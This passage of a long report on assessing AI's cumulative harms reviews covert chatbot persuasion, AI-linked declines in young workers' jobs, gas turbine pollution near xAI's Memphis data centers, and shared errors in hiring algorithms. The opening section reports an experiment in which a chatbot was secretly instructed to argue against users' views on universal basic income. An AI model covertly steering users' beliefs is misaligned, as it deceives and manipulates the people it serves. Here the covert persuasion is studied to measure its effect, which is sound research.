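If many weak or misleading messages gradually change what people believe, unreliable content would be a strong candidate for cumulative assessment. The best recent test of repeated small exposures is a study of persuasion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

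One group kept the ordinary chatbot. A second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert campaign would have shifted support by 1 percentage point (95 percent confidence interval, −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points.

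The team found little sign that the effect accumulated. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Word count also does not explain why the covert messages had less effect than the open conversation. Participants who received any covert argument probably read two or three passages of about 54 words each, or half to three-quarters of the 212 words in the open conversation. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of words, it should have been at least half as large as the open conversation's, but the team estimated that it was only about a fifth as large for these participants. In the terms used for chemical mixtures, the combined effect was less than additive.

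One explanation is that the effect fades, just as phthalates leave the body within hours. The covert effect was about three times the average among participants who had an opportunity for such a conversation in the day before the final survey, although this comparison was not randomized. Another explanation is that a passing mention is easy to ignore, whereas people have to respond to an argument that lasts several minutes.

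Exposure was also very low. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of the second group's conversations, and 40 percent of that group never encountered it, even after the team added features that encouraged talk about the economy. More exposure might have a cumulative effect, but it might also drive participants away, since they were already slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

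All the participants were users, whom the team paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. A non-user who reads machine-written articles on a hundred unconnected sites has no single chatbot to become suspicious of, so she may be less protected. But those sites follow no common instruction and may push her in different directions, which would weaken the total effect. The experiment also tested arguments about a policy, not false statements of fact. It is evidence against the idea that the effects of small amounts of persuasion inevitably build up, but an assessor cannot use it to estimate how much harm unreliable articles do.

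Small effects can also add up across a population even if they don't accumulate in any one person. If a covert campaign shifted support by 1 point in an electorate of a million, 10,000 votes would change. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

Other losses exist only across a group of works and can't be detected in any one of them. Williams (2025), in *Generative AI's Other Environmental Problem*, cites an experiment in which writers who used AI produced short stories that were individually more creative but more alike as a set. She also cites a study of scientists in which AI users published 67 percent more papers while the range of topics narrowed. Williams compares this to an overgrazed common pasture, where each herder gets the full benefit of adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage. The comparison fits arXiv, where an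 author gets full credit for a thin paper but shares the delay with everyone else in the queue.

### Is it really pollution?

AI adds good information as well as bad, whereas soot has no comparable benefits. A small business can now publish a clear page in a language its owner writes poorly. Conversations with AI have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, according to a review that Velez and colleagues cite. An assessment that treated all machine-written text as a burden would therefore be worthless. The National Academies' committee offers a reasonable solution by listing resources separately from stressors. Separate lists make sense because a correct article does not make up for the time a moderator spent on bad ones.

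Another objection is that spam, content farms and poor papers existed long before chatbots. This is true, so they belong in the baseline, and an assessor would be wrong to blame AI for every bad page. But such material is now easier to produce. Boboris notes that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and that moderators had to restrain only the few who went far beyond it. Researchers can also measure the change directly, because they have archives of the web from before 2022.

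Laboratories can agree that a gas damages the lungs, but editors often disagree about whether a paper lacks substance, and arXiv's mission is to share research quickly rather than certify it. Avasthi objects that arXiv's cap makes the pace of science depend on how many hours volunteers can spare, and that AI-assisted research is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She is right that volunteers' time is scarce, but arXiv has to ration its queue somehow until it has more moderators or better tools, and it describes the cap as a stopgap until then. An assessor can avoid much of the argument by counting things that do not require judging quality, such as days of delay, hours of checking and nonexistent references.

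The most serious objection is that officials who set a budget for information pollution would have to decide who may publish and what counts as pollution. Russia's 2022 law against "false information" about its armed forces shows how easily such a power becomes censorship. In the United States, the Constitution protects many false statements, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors. Detection errors would make matters worse, because if officials relied on a detector like Open Pangram, people who publish in two languages would face false accusations about six times as often as those who publish only in English.

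*Collective Societal Risks* answers a milder objection, that regulating AI design would stifle innovation, by noting that companies still innovate in medicines and food additives, which undergo safety assessment. That reply doesn't help much here, because a food additive is not speech. A better reply is that measuring a burden does not require licensing writers, and that some limits ignore content altogether. A city can restrict the volume of loudspeakers without judging the speeches, and arXiv's cap applies to good and bad papers alike. Even neutral limits suppress some good work when a government imposes them, whereas an author whom arXiv turns away can publish elsewhere. Public money for moderators and maintainers would let them handle more submissions without restricting anyone.

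## Can job losses caused by AI be assessed in this way?

Job loss is easier to measure than information pollution, because governments and payroll companies already count jobs, hours and earnings, often every month. It is harder to work out how many of the losses AI caused.

### How exposed is an occupation?

Economists start with the tasks people do, which O*NET, a US government database, lists for each occupation. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had human raters and the language model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half without lowering the quality of the work. In their middle measure, a task counts fully if a model could save that much time alone and half if it would also need extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three of which count fully and four half, would score (3 + 0.5 × 4)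 ÷ 10, or 0.5.

Other measures rely on how well AI performs or how people use it. A Swedish index ranks occupations by how well AI does on tests of the abilities they need. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) places software developers at the 98.9th percentile of this index and roofers at the 0.3rd. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, classifies users' conversations by task and by whether people hand the work to the model or do it with the model.

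An exposure score of 0.5 means that AI could speed up about half of an occupation's tasks, not that half the jobs will disappear. If translation becomes twice as fast, an agency might lay off half its translators, or it might cut its prices and win enough new orders to keep them all. An exposure score is therefore more like a list of the chemicals stored in a factory than a measurement of how much of them people nearby have absorbed.

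### From occupations to places

An assessor scores a town by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Occupations | Workers | Exposure score | Workers × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and call-center staff | 3,000 | 0.60 | 1,800 |
| Software developers and writers | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
| Nurses and teachers | 2,500 | 0.30 | 750 |
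| Shop and restaurant staff | 2,000 | 0.20 | 400 |
| Builders, drivers and cleaners | 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 3,450 |

The town's score is 3,450 ÷ 10,000, or 0.345. If 2,000 of the office staff were builders instead, it would be 0.235. Such scores can rank towns by exposure, but using them to estimate job losses requires evidence about how employment has changed in more and less exposed places.

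The model for such evidence is *Robots and Jobs* (2020), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots in 722 American commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They knew how many robots each industry had installed, but not where. They estimated each zone's exposure by multiplying each industry's increase in robots per thousand workers by its share of local employment, then adding up the results. If car factories installed 20 extra robots per thousand workers, and 5 percent of a zone's workers made cars, the car industry would add 1 robot per thousand workers (20 × 0.05) to the zone's exposure.

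An American industry might install robots because it was already in trouble at home. Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each industry's robot adoption from that of the same industry in five European countries, to avoid mistaking that trouble for an effect of robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with areas that got none. In a place with 100,000 residents of working age, that is 390 fewer people in work.

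The estimated national effects were about half as large, 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods. An assessor who wanted to know where burdens accumulate would use the local figures. Neither set of estimates applies everywhere. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found, for example, that new service jobs in Germany made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots.

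Job losses from AI are harder to assign to places, because a company in one city can use AI to replace a translator in another country. In the nearest American equivalent to the robot study, a US Census Bureau working paper titled *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) sorted each industry in each state by its exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while it held steady in less exposed industries. State-level data can't show which towns lost the jobs.

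### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at US firms. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If young people's jobs in the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as in the others, there would have been 110 in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

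Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The losses among the young were largest in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rose where people mostly use it as a collaborator. Base pay hardly changed.

Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. That makes the harm hard to trace to individuals, because employers don't notify anyone about jobs they never advertise. A graduate who sends 200 applications can't know which rejections, if any, were due to AI.

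The size of the loss depends on the baseline. It is 11 percent compared with 2022 and 19 percent compared with less exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths, the gap was 18 percentage points, but it shrank to 9 once they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. They do not know which figure is better. The adjustment hides part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, but 18 is too high if graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

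The gap is smaller or less certain in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, but only 2 points in a large government survey, which is within the margin of error. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a gap of roughly 12 to 13 percent between young and older workers in the monthly US household survey. But the number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed, so the gap came largely from changes in the groups they were compared with.

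Results from Europe vary too. Lodefalk and colleagues used monthly records for all employees in Sweden and found that, by early 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen 5.5 percent relative to those in less exposed jobs at the same employers, while employment of exposed workers over 50 had risen 1.3 percent. Kauhanen and Rouvinen used a similar method in Finland and found no such effect. According to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI* (2026), permanent hires of young people in France have fallen faster in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not clearly diverged from that at other firms.

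### Two answers from Denmark

Apart from the French comparison of firms, these studies measure which jobs AI could affect, not which employers use it. The Danish study *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) examines use in more detail. It draws on a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations including software development, journalism and office work. It links their answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compares workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

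Average earnings and hours had not diverged, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day. Young Danes in exposed occupations had fallen behind, as in the United States, but no further at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that adoption had not caused this.

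Six months later, Danish central bank economists reached a different answer in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026). They used an official survey to find firms that first used AI in 2023, estimated each firm's growth trend from 2021 and 2022, and measured how far it later departed from that trend. After two years, employment relative to trend was 6 percent lower at the adopters than at comparable firms without AI. By late 2025 the gap was 11 percent. It came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not dismiss more people. Adopters' employment was about 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations, compared with 7 percent in others.

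Differences in timing help reconcile the two findings. Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop in December 2024, and the gap in the later study nearly doubled between early and late 2025. The central bank economists also singled out the earliest adopters, which had the most time to change their hiring, while many workplaces in the other survey had probably begun to encourage chatbots only recently.

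The newer result is also open to doubt, because the early adopters may have been growing unusually fast as firms recovered from the pandemic in 2021 and 2022, and would have slowed down anyway. The estimate has changed since June, when *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), slides from an earlier version, put the two-year gap at 8 percent, or about 14 percent when the economists weighted the other firms to resemble the adopters more closely. The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm that adopts AI may be changing its whole strategy.

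Both Danish studies treat people or firms without AI as an unaffected comparison group, but that assumption can't be taken for granted when assessing harm to non-users. If AI lowered the price of translation so much that every translator lost a fifth of her income, whether or not she used it, users and non-users would still earn the same as each other, and comparing them would show no effect. If firms with AI took customers from firms without it, the same comparison would even make AI look good for jobs. These studies are good evidence about what happens to people who adopt AI, but they could miss most of the harm to adopters' competitors.

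### What the totals look like

If AI had already destroyed many jobs overall, national figures should show some sign of it. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review by Stanford economists, reports that unemployment among American workers since 2022 rose by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Recent graduates are in a worse position. Their unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before.

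Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with their unemployment in earlier summers, and with that of older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant increase, even after adding people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. But a young person who takes a café job instead of an office job counts as employed, so unemployment figures would not show her loss.

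Some of the gap between young and older workers may come from gains by the older ones. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) analyzes 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It looks at foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI, because conditions in a branch's own market are less likely to have caused the adoption. Junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce, mostly because the branches employed more senior people. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7 percent over five years and junior employment fell by 3 percent.

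Total employment figures can hide losses concentrated in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19 percent shortfall in their exposed jobs would hardly affect total employment. An assessor of cumulative burdens would want figures for small groups and places, where national surveys are least reliable.

### Translators and illustrators

Payroll records also leave out freelancers. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared freelancers on the website Upwork in occupations that generative AI affects, such as proofreading and copy-editing, with those in other occupations. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the affected occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. After image generators came out, freelancers in design and image work got nearly 4 percent fewer jobs and earned about 9 percent less. A strong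 record of past work did not protect freelancers from these losses.

In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) applied an adapted version of the robot study's local method to translators, comparing 695 American labor markets between 2010 and 2023. Where use of Google Translate rose by one percentage point more, the number of translators grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimated that the country had 28,000 fewer translating jobs as a result. Most of these were jobs that employers never created, as was the case for young workers in the payroll study.

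In a January 2024 survey of about 800 members of Britain's Society of Authors, 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. These shares may be too high, because people who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey and a translator may not know why a client stopped sending work.

None of this evidence cleanly separates freelancers who use AI from those who don't. Website records show contracts and pay, but usually not how someone did the work. An invented example shows why the difference matters. A translator charges 12 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day, so she earns $300. Her clients then start sending her machine drafts to correct, at 6 cents a word. If she corrects 5,000 words a day, she still earns $300, though she may like the work less. A colleague who refuses to use machine drafts and still translates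 2,500 words a day earns $150 at the new price, unless he can find clients who will pay extra for work done without AI.

In this example, the non-user bears the whole loss because his competitors have become faster. The fall in human-made images on the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied fits this pattern. But using AI would not protect everybody. If every translator corrected 5,000 words a day and clients needed no more text than before, half the translators would have no work.

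### Interest rates, offshoring or AI?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and companies often respond by hiring less. Over the same years, many companies learned to manage remote staff, which also made it easier to move work abroad. Jobs done on a screen are the most exposed to AI and also the easiest to offshore.

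Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the job losses to interest rates. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but their evidence deserves an answer. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About half of the decline in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before companies could buy a business version of ChatGPT.

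They also showed that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Imagine an occupation with 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65. For one year, it hires nobody and nobody leaves. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 to 300, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size, because as many workers age into it as age out. Employment of young workers has fallen by 25 percent, although the freeze applied to all ages.

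Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates does not explain their result, because allowing for it narrowed the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Both sides use the same research on interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks hardest, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data to show that the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the data predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how rate rises affected software companies.

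Data over a longer period are better evidence that the decline in exposed occupations is not only the end of their pandemic boom. Their advantage over other jobs had disappeared by November 2022, and a decline caused only by the end of the boom should have stopped then. It continued for more than three years, even as interest rates leveled off and fell.

Sweden provides a cleaner test of timing, because its central bank began raising interest rates seven months before ChatGPT came out. In 4.6 million job advertisements, Lodefalk and colleagues found that advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others mainly after the rate rise. The further drop after ChatGPT's release was about half as large and not statistically significant. With a different exposure measure, however, more of the drop falls in the ChatGPT period. Young people's employment in exposed jobs also fell fastest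 in 2024 and 2025, which fits a gradual spread of AI much better than a rate rise in 2022.

Researchers can test whether offshoring explains the pattern by looking at AI-exposed jobs that must be done in person, such as bank teller or receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern among young workers in these jobs. In Sweden, the additional fall in job advertisements after ChatGPT's release occurred only in jobs that people can't do from home. Both results weaken the idea that offshoring explains everything. But Lambert and Schindler found in data from online profiles that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring, so the question remains unsettled.

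Each method removes some rival explanations and leaves others.

| Method | What it can rule out | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Compare exposed and less exposed occupations | Changes that affect all jobs equally | Other features of exposed jobs, such as college education |
| Compare jobs within one employer | Most shocks to that employer, including much of the effect of interest rates | Employers that close, and freelancers |
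| Compare dates | Causes that began much earlier or later | Slow effects, and causes that began together |
| Compare firms with and without AI | Shocks to a whole industry | Other differences between the firms, and harm to competitors |
| Compare places | National shocks, if they hit every place alike | Losses spread thinly over a country or abroad |

Estimates supported by several methods deserve the most trust. Interest rates probably explain much of the general fall in job advertisements in 2022 and 2023. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to monetary policy, which leaves most of it unexplained. AI is the most likely cause of much of the decline in young workers' jobs since 2024, but the loss it caused could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent of those jobs to well over a tenth. Researchers can't confidently attribute a single worker's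 job loss to AI, and attributing it to one AI company is even harder.

### Is a lost job a cost to society?

Even if economists agreed on the number of jobs lost to AI, many would object to treating that number like a quantity of soot. The translator's loss falls outside Laffont's definition of an externality because it works through prices. Economists call this kind of harm a pecuniary externality. Suppose a client pays a translator $1,000 for a job that an AI service would do equally well for $50. If the client switches, he saves $950. The translator fills the same hours with other work that pays $700, so she loses $300, but together they are $650 better off.

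Standard welfare economics therefore does not count her loss as waste, and a tax on AI that kept her in her old job would cost society $650 to save her $300. Any new competitor, such as a bakery, harms existing sellers in the same way, and few people want an impact assessment for each one.

One reply is that the client doesn't compensate the translator. The $650 is a gain for society only in the sense that he could compensate her and still come out ahead. A million clients may each save a little while a few thousand translators lose their careers, and a cumulative assessment is meant to show that pattern. Defenders of the standard view can accept this and conclude that governments should pay for retraining or income support instead of restricting AI. That is a good argument about the remedy, but officials would still have to find out who had lost and how much.

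Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz challenged the efficiency claim itself in 1986, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. The claim that price effects cancel out relies on people being able to insure against every risk. Nobody sells a policy that pays out when a profession becomes obsolete, partly because insurers can't easily distinguish bad luck from lack of effort. The translator therefore bears the whole risk, and a dollar matters more to her after she loses her clients than to the person who saved it. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that under such conditions, price effects generally affect efficiency, and that suitable taxes and subsidies could in principle make some people better off and nobody worse off. But the theorem doesn't show that the economy has too much automation, and a government might not know enough to choose the right taxes.

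More recent models address automation directly. Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* models displaced workers who need years to move into new occupations and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A company deciding whether to automate weighs its costs today against its later savings, discounted at the market interest rate. It ignores that the people it displaces need income now much more than cheaper goods later. In the model, a government that cared only about efficiency would slow automation but not stop it.

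Acemoglu and Restrepo have analyzed another cause, which is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, for example because of a union. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 in her next best job, and software that does her work costs $27 an hour to run. Her employer saves $3 an hour by replacing her, and she loses $10. Society uses $27 worth of resources to free labor worth $20, so it is $7 an hour poorer. Their paper *Automation and Rent Dissipation* estimates that losses of this kind offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation in the United States since 1980.

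If the software cost $5 an hour, the same replacement would benefit society by $15. Cheap and capable AI is therefore less likely to be wasteful in this sense than expensive AI that barely beats a worker, even though it may displace more people. Companies may also adopt useful AI too slowly, since they can't capture all the benefits to their customers. Whether the economy is adopting too much AI depends on which effect is larger, and the employment studies cannot show which is.

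To find out, researchers would need to know what displaced people do next and what they earn. Lodefalk and colleagues did not follow young Swedes into other occupations or industries. If most of them found similar pay elsewhere within months, the standard view would be well supported. Earlier layoffs give some reason for doubt. In a study of Pennsylvania workers in the 1980s, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving employees who lost their jobs when their firms were in trouble still earned about 25 percent less years later. But AI has so far mostly reduced the hiring of young people, who have spent fewer years in one job and have more time to choose another.

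## What happens when several AI burdens fall on the same people?

Researchers usually study one harm of AI at a time. Employment studies, for example, can estimate how many young people AI has kept out of office jobs, but they can't show whether the same people also breathe exhaust from a data center. Around Memphis, Tennessee, AI has added several burdens to places that already had a good deal of pollution. In hiring, researchers have begun to measure how often several AI programs reject the same applicant.

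### The turbines around Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI opened a data center called Colossus 1 in southwest Memphis in mid-2024, powered partly by gas turbines. Satellite images showed turbines on the site that June, when the county had no air permit on file for them, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online timeline of the dispute. The county health department approved a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

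The nearby neighborhood of Boxtown is historically Black and still mostly Black. Chunrong Jia and Jeffery Foran, of the University of Memphis, sampled the air in southwest Memphis in 2008 and estimated in 2013 that the cancer risk from its toxic pollutants was about four times the national average. xAI later added its exhaust to this already polluted air.

Measurements since then conflict. The city had the air sampled over two days in June 2025 and reported no dangerous pollution levels, but did not test for ozone, the main component of smog. That August, *Time* magazine published an analysis of satellite data by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the data center were 79 percent higher than before xAI arrived. Two days of sampling is too little to establish what residents normally breathe. Satellites measure gas through the whole depth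 of the atmosphere rather than at street level, and the peak can rise while the average stays almost unchanged.

xAI put a gas power plant for its next data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles from Boxtown. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. The complaint alleges that xAI began installing turbines without permits in August 2025 and had at least 27 by April, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). It also alleges that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, each year. That would probably make the plant the largest industrial source of these gases in greater Memphis, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

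By mid-May there were 57 turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reported that by November the alleged emissions had risen to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. These emissions figures are estimates of what the turbines could release, not measurements of what reaches the neighbors.

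xAI argues that it did what the regulator allowed. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental department told the company that the turbines needed no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The plaintiffs answer that each machine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state had told xAI about its position, but held that this did not bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source. Her ruling lets the lawsuit continue without deciding what penalty, if any, xAI owes.

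The federal government has taken the company's side. On 19 October, the court rejected a Justice Department attempt to end the case. Five days later, Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reported that the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the lawsuit. Other plaintiffs have brought a proposed class action over the plant's noise. xAI and SpaceX say that suit rests on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

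### Did any agency add up the burdens?

There appears to be no public record of an agency assessing the combined effect of the sites on residents. Shelby County regulates air pollution around Colossus 1, and Mississippi regulates the Southaven plant. According to the complaint, which the environmental law group Earthjustice helped bring, xAI is also planning a third data center even closer to the gas plant.

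The Clean Air Act does require a limited cumulative check. A company that wants to build a large new source of pollution in an area with acceptable air must normally show, one pollutant at a time, that its emissions and existing pollution together will stay within the legal limits. Mississippi let the turbines start without this check by treating them as exempt. In March 2026 the state approved permits for a permanent gas plant at the site, which should be ready in early 2027, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

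Even a full permit review would not have assessed the exhaust and noise together, or considered how ill or poor the neighbors already were. Earthjustice (2026) called Southaven "a community already burdened by air pollution" when it asked the court to stop the turbines, but the case is about whether one plant needed a permit. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to require a wider assessment before any major expansion of AI infrastructure, including a test of whether the social benefits justify the environmental harm.

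### What data centers cost the public in health

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the health costs of air pollution from US data centers, including those that do not run AI. If data centers use 5 percent of a region's electricity, the study attributes 5 percent of the pollution from the region's power plants to them. It adds exhaust from backup diesel generators, assuming they emit a tenth of what their permits allow. It then uses an EPA model to estimate where the pollution travels, how many people it harms, and the cost of that harm in dollars.

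| | 2023 | 2028, slow growth | 2028, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health cost | $6.7 billion | $11.7 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Premature deaths | 433 | 705 | 1,262 |
| Cost per household | $47 | $79 | $142 |
| Share of the health cost of fuel burned outside vehicles | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% |

The national cost is modest but unevenly distributed. In the worst-affected county, the cost per household in 2023 was roughly $330, about seven times the average and 200 times the lowest. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, partly because coal plants there supply data centers in Virginia.

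The health costs of data centers also tend to fall on people who already breathe dirty air. Across counties, their correlation with the health costs of all fuel burned outside vehicles was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Part of this result comes from the method, which assigns data centers a share of the pollution from the same power plants that create much of the existing burden. But the overlap is still real, because a new data center that buys power from an old coal plant adds to the pollution that the plant's neighbors breathe.

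These are modeled estimates, not counts of actual illness. The model's emission data reflect regulations as of May 2018, and its most detailed results are for whole counties, which are much larger than Boxtown. Han and colleagues did not model on-site gas plants separately, so we can learn little about Southaven from their totals. They warn against using the results to support or oppose any particular project.

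### Electricity bills and tax revenue

A data center can raise its neighbors' electricity bills if a utility has to build power plants and lines for it and spreads the cost over all customers. PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. In 2025 its independent market monitor calculated that demand from data centers, including forecast demand, had added $9.3 billion to what the region would pay in one year to keep enough power plants available. Customers pay most of these costs through their bills.

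But new demand can lower prices by spreading the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted prices had tended to fall in the states where demand grew most over the previous five years. The effect depends on how much spare capacity a region has and how its regulators divide the costs. In 2024 Virginia's legislative audit commission found that data centers were paying their fair share under existing rates. It still expected a typical household's monthly bill to rise by $14 to $37 by 2040, not counting inflation, because utilities would have to build more to meet new demand.

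Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, defends the Southaven plant partly on the grounds that xAI's $20 billion investment in the state would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers. The claim about rates is plausible, because a utility doesn't need to build as much for a company that generates its own power. But the turbines that may keep bills from rising across the state also expose one nearby community to exhaust and noise, which average bills don't measure.

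Tax revenue is the clearest local benefit of data centers. The Virginia commission found that they supplied 31 percent of local revenue in Loudoun County, which has the world's largest concentration of them. But their pollution also reaches places that don't share in that revenue. Han and colleagues estimate that exhaust from Virginia's backup generators costs each household about $30 a year in Loudoun and $47 in Montgomery County, Maryland, which receives none of Loudoun's taxes. In 2025 the Memphis council matched benefits to burdens more closely by deciding to spend a quarter of the city property tax from xAI on neighborhoods within five miles of the site.

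### Three employers and one applicant

People who apply for a job or a loan do not themselves use any program that screens them. If one employer's program wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, she can apply to another employer, but this only helps if the second employer's program doesn't make the same mistake.

Suppose three employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all three. If the programs' errors are independent, about 8 people (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent) will be wrongly rejected by all three. If the programs make identical errors, 200 people (20 percent) will be.

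| Wrongly rejected by | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| No employer | 512 people | 800 people |
| One employer | 384 | 0 |
| Two employers | 96 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 200 |
| Total wrongful rejections | 600 | 600 |

Each employer could truthfully report a 20 percent error rate in both cases. An auditor who checked each program separately would find no difference between the two cases, although the second shuts out 25 times as many people.

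Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, compared many decision-makers using the same algorithm to a farming region that plants a single crop. They proved that this can lower the overall quality of decisions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each decision-maker used before. When employers judge candidates separately, one can spot a good candidate whom another has missed.

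In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example, identical programs score 0.20 ÷ 0.008, or 25.

The team expected the score to rise when developers build their systems from the same parts. Sharing training data generally did raise it, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. Among image models, those trained from scratch had the most overlap. Most of the overlap disappeared when the team measured it between racial groups instead of individuals. A fairness audit that compares only group averages could therefore miss a person whom every program rejects.

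### Evidence from commercial systems

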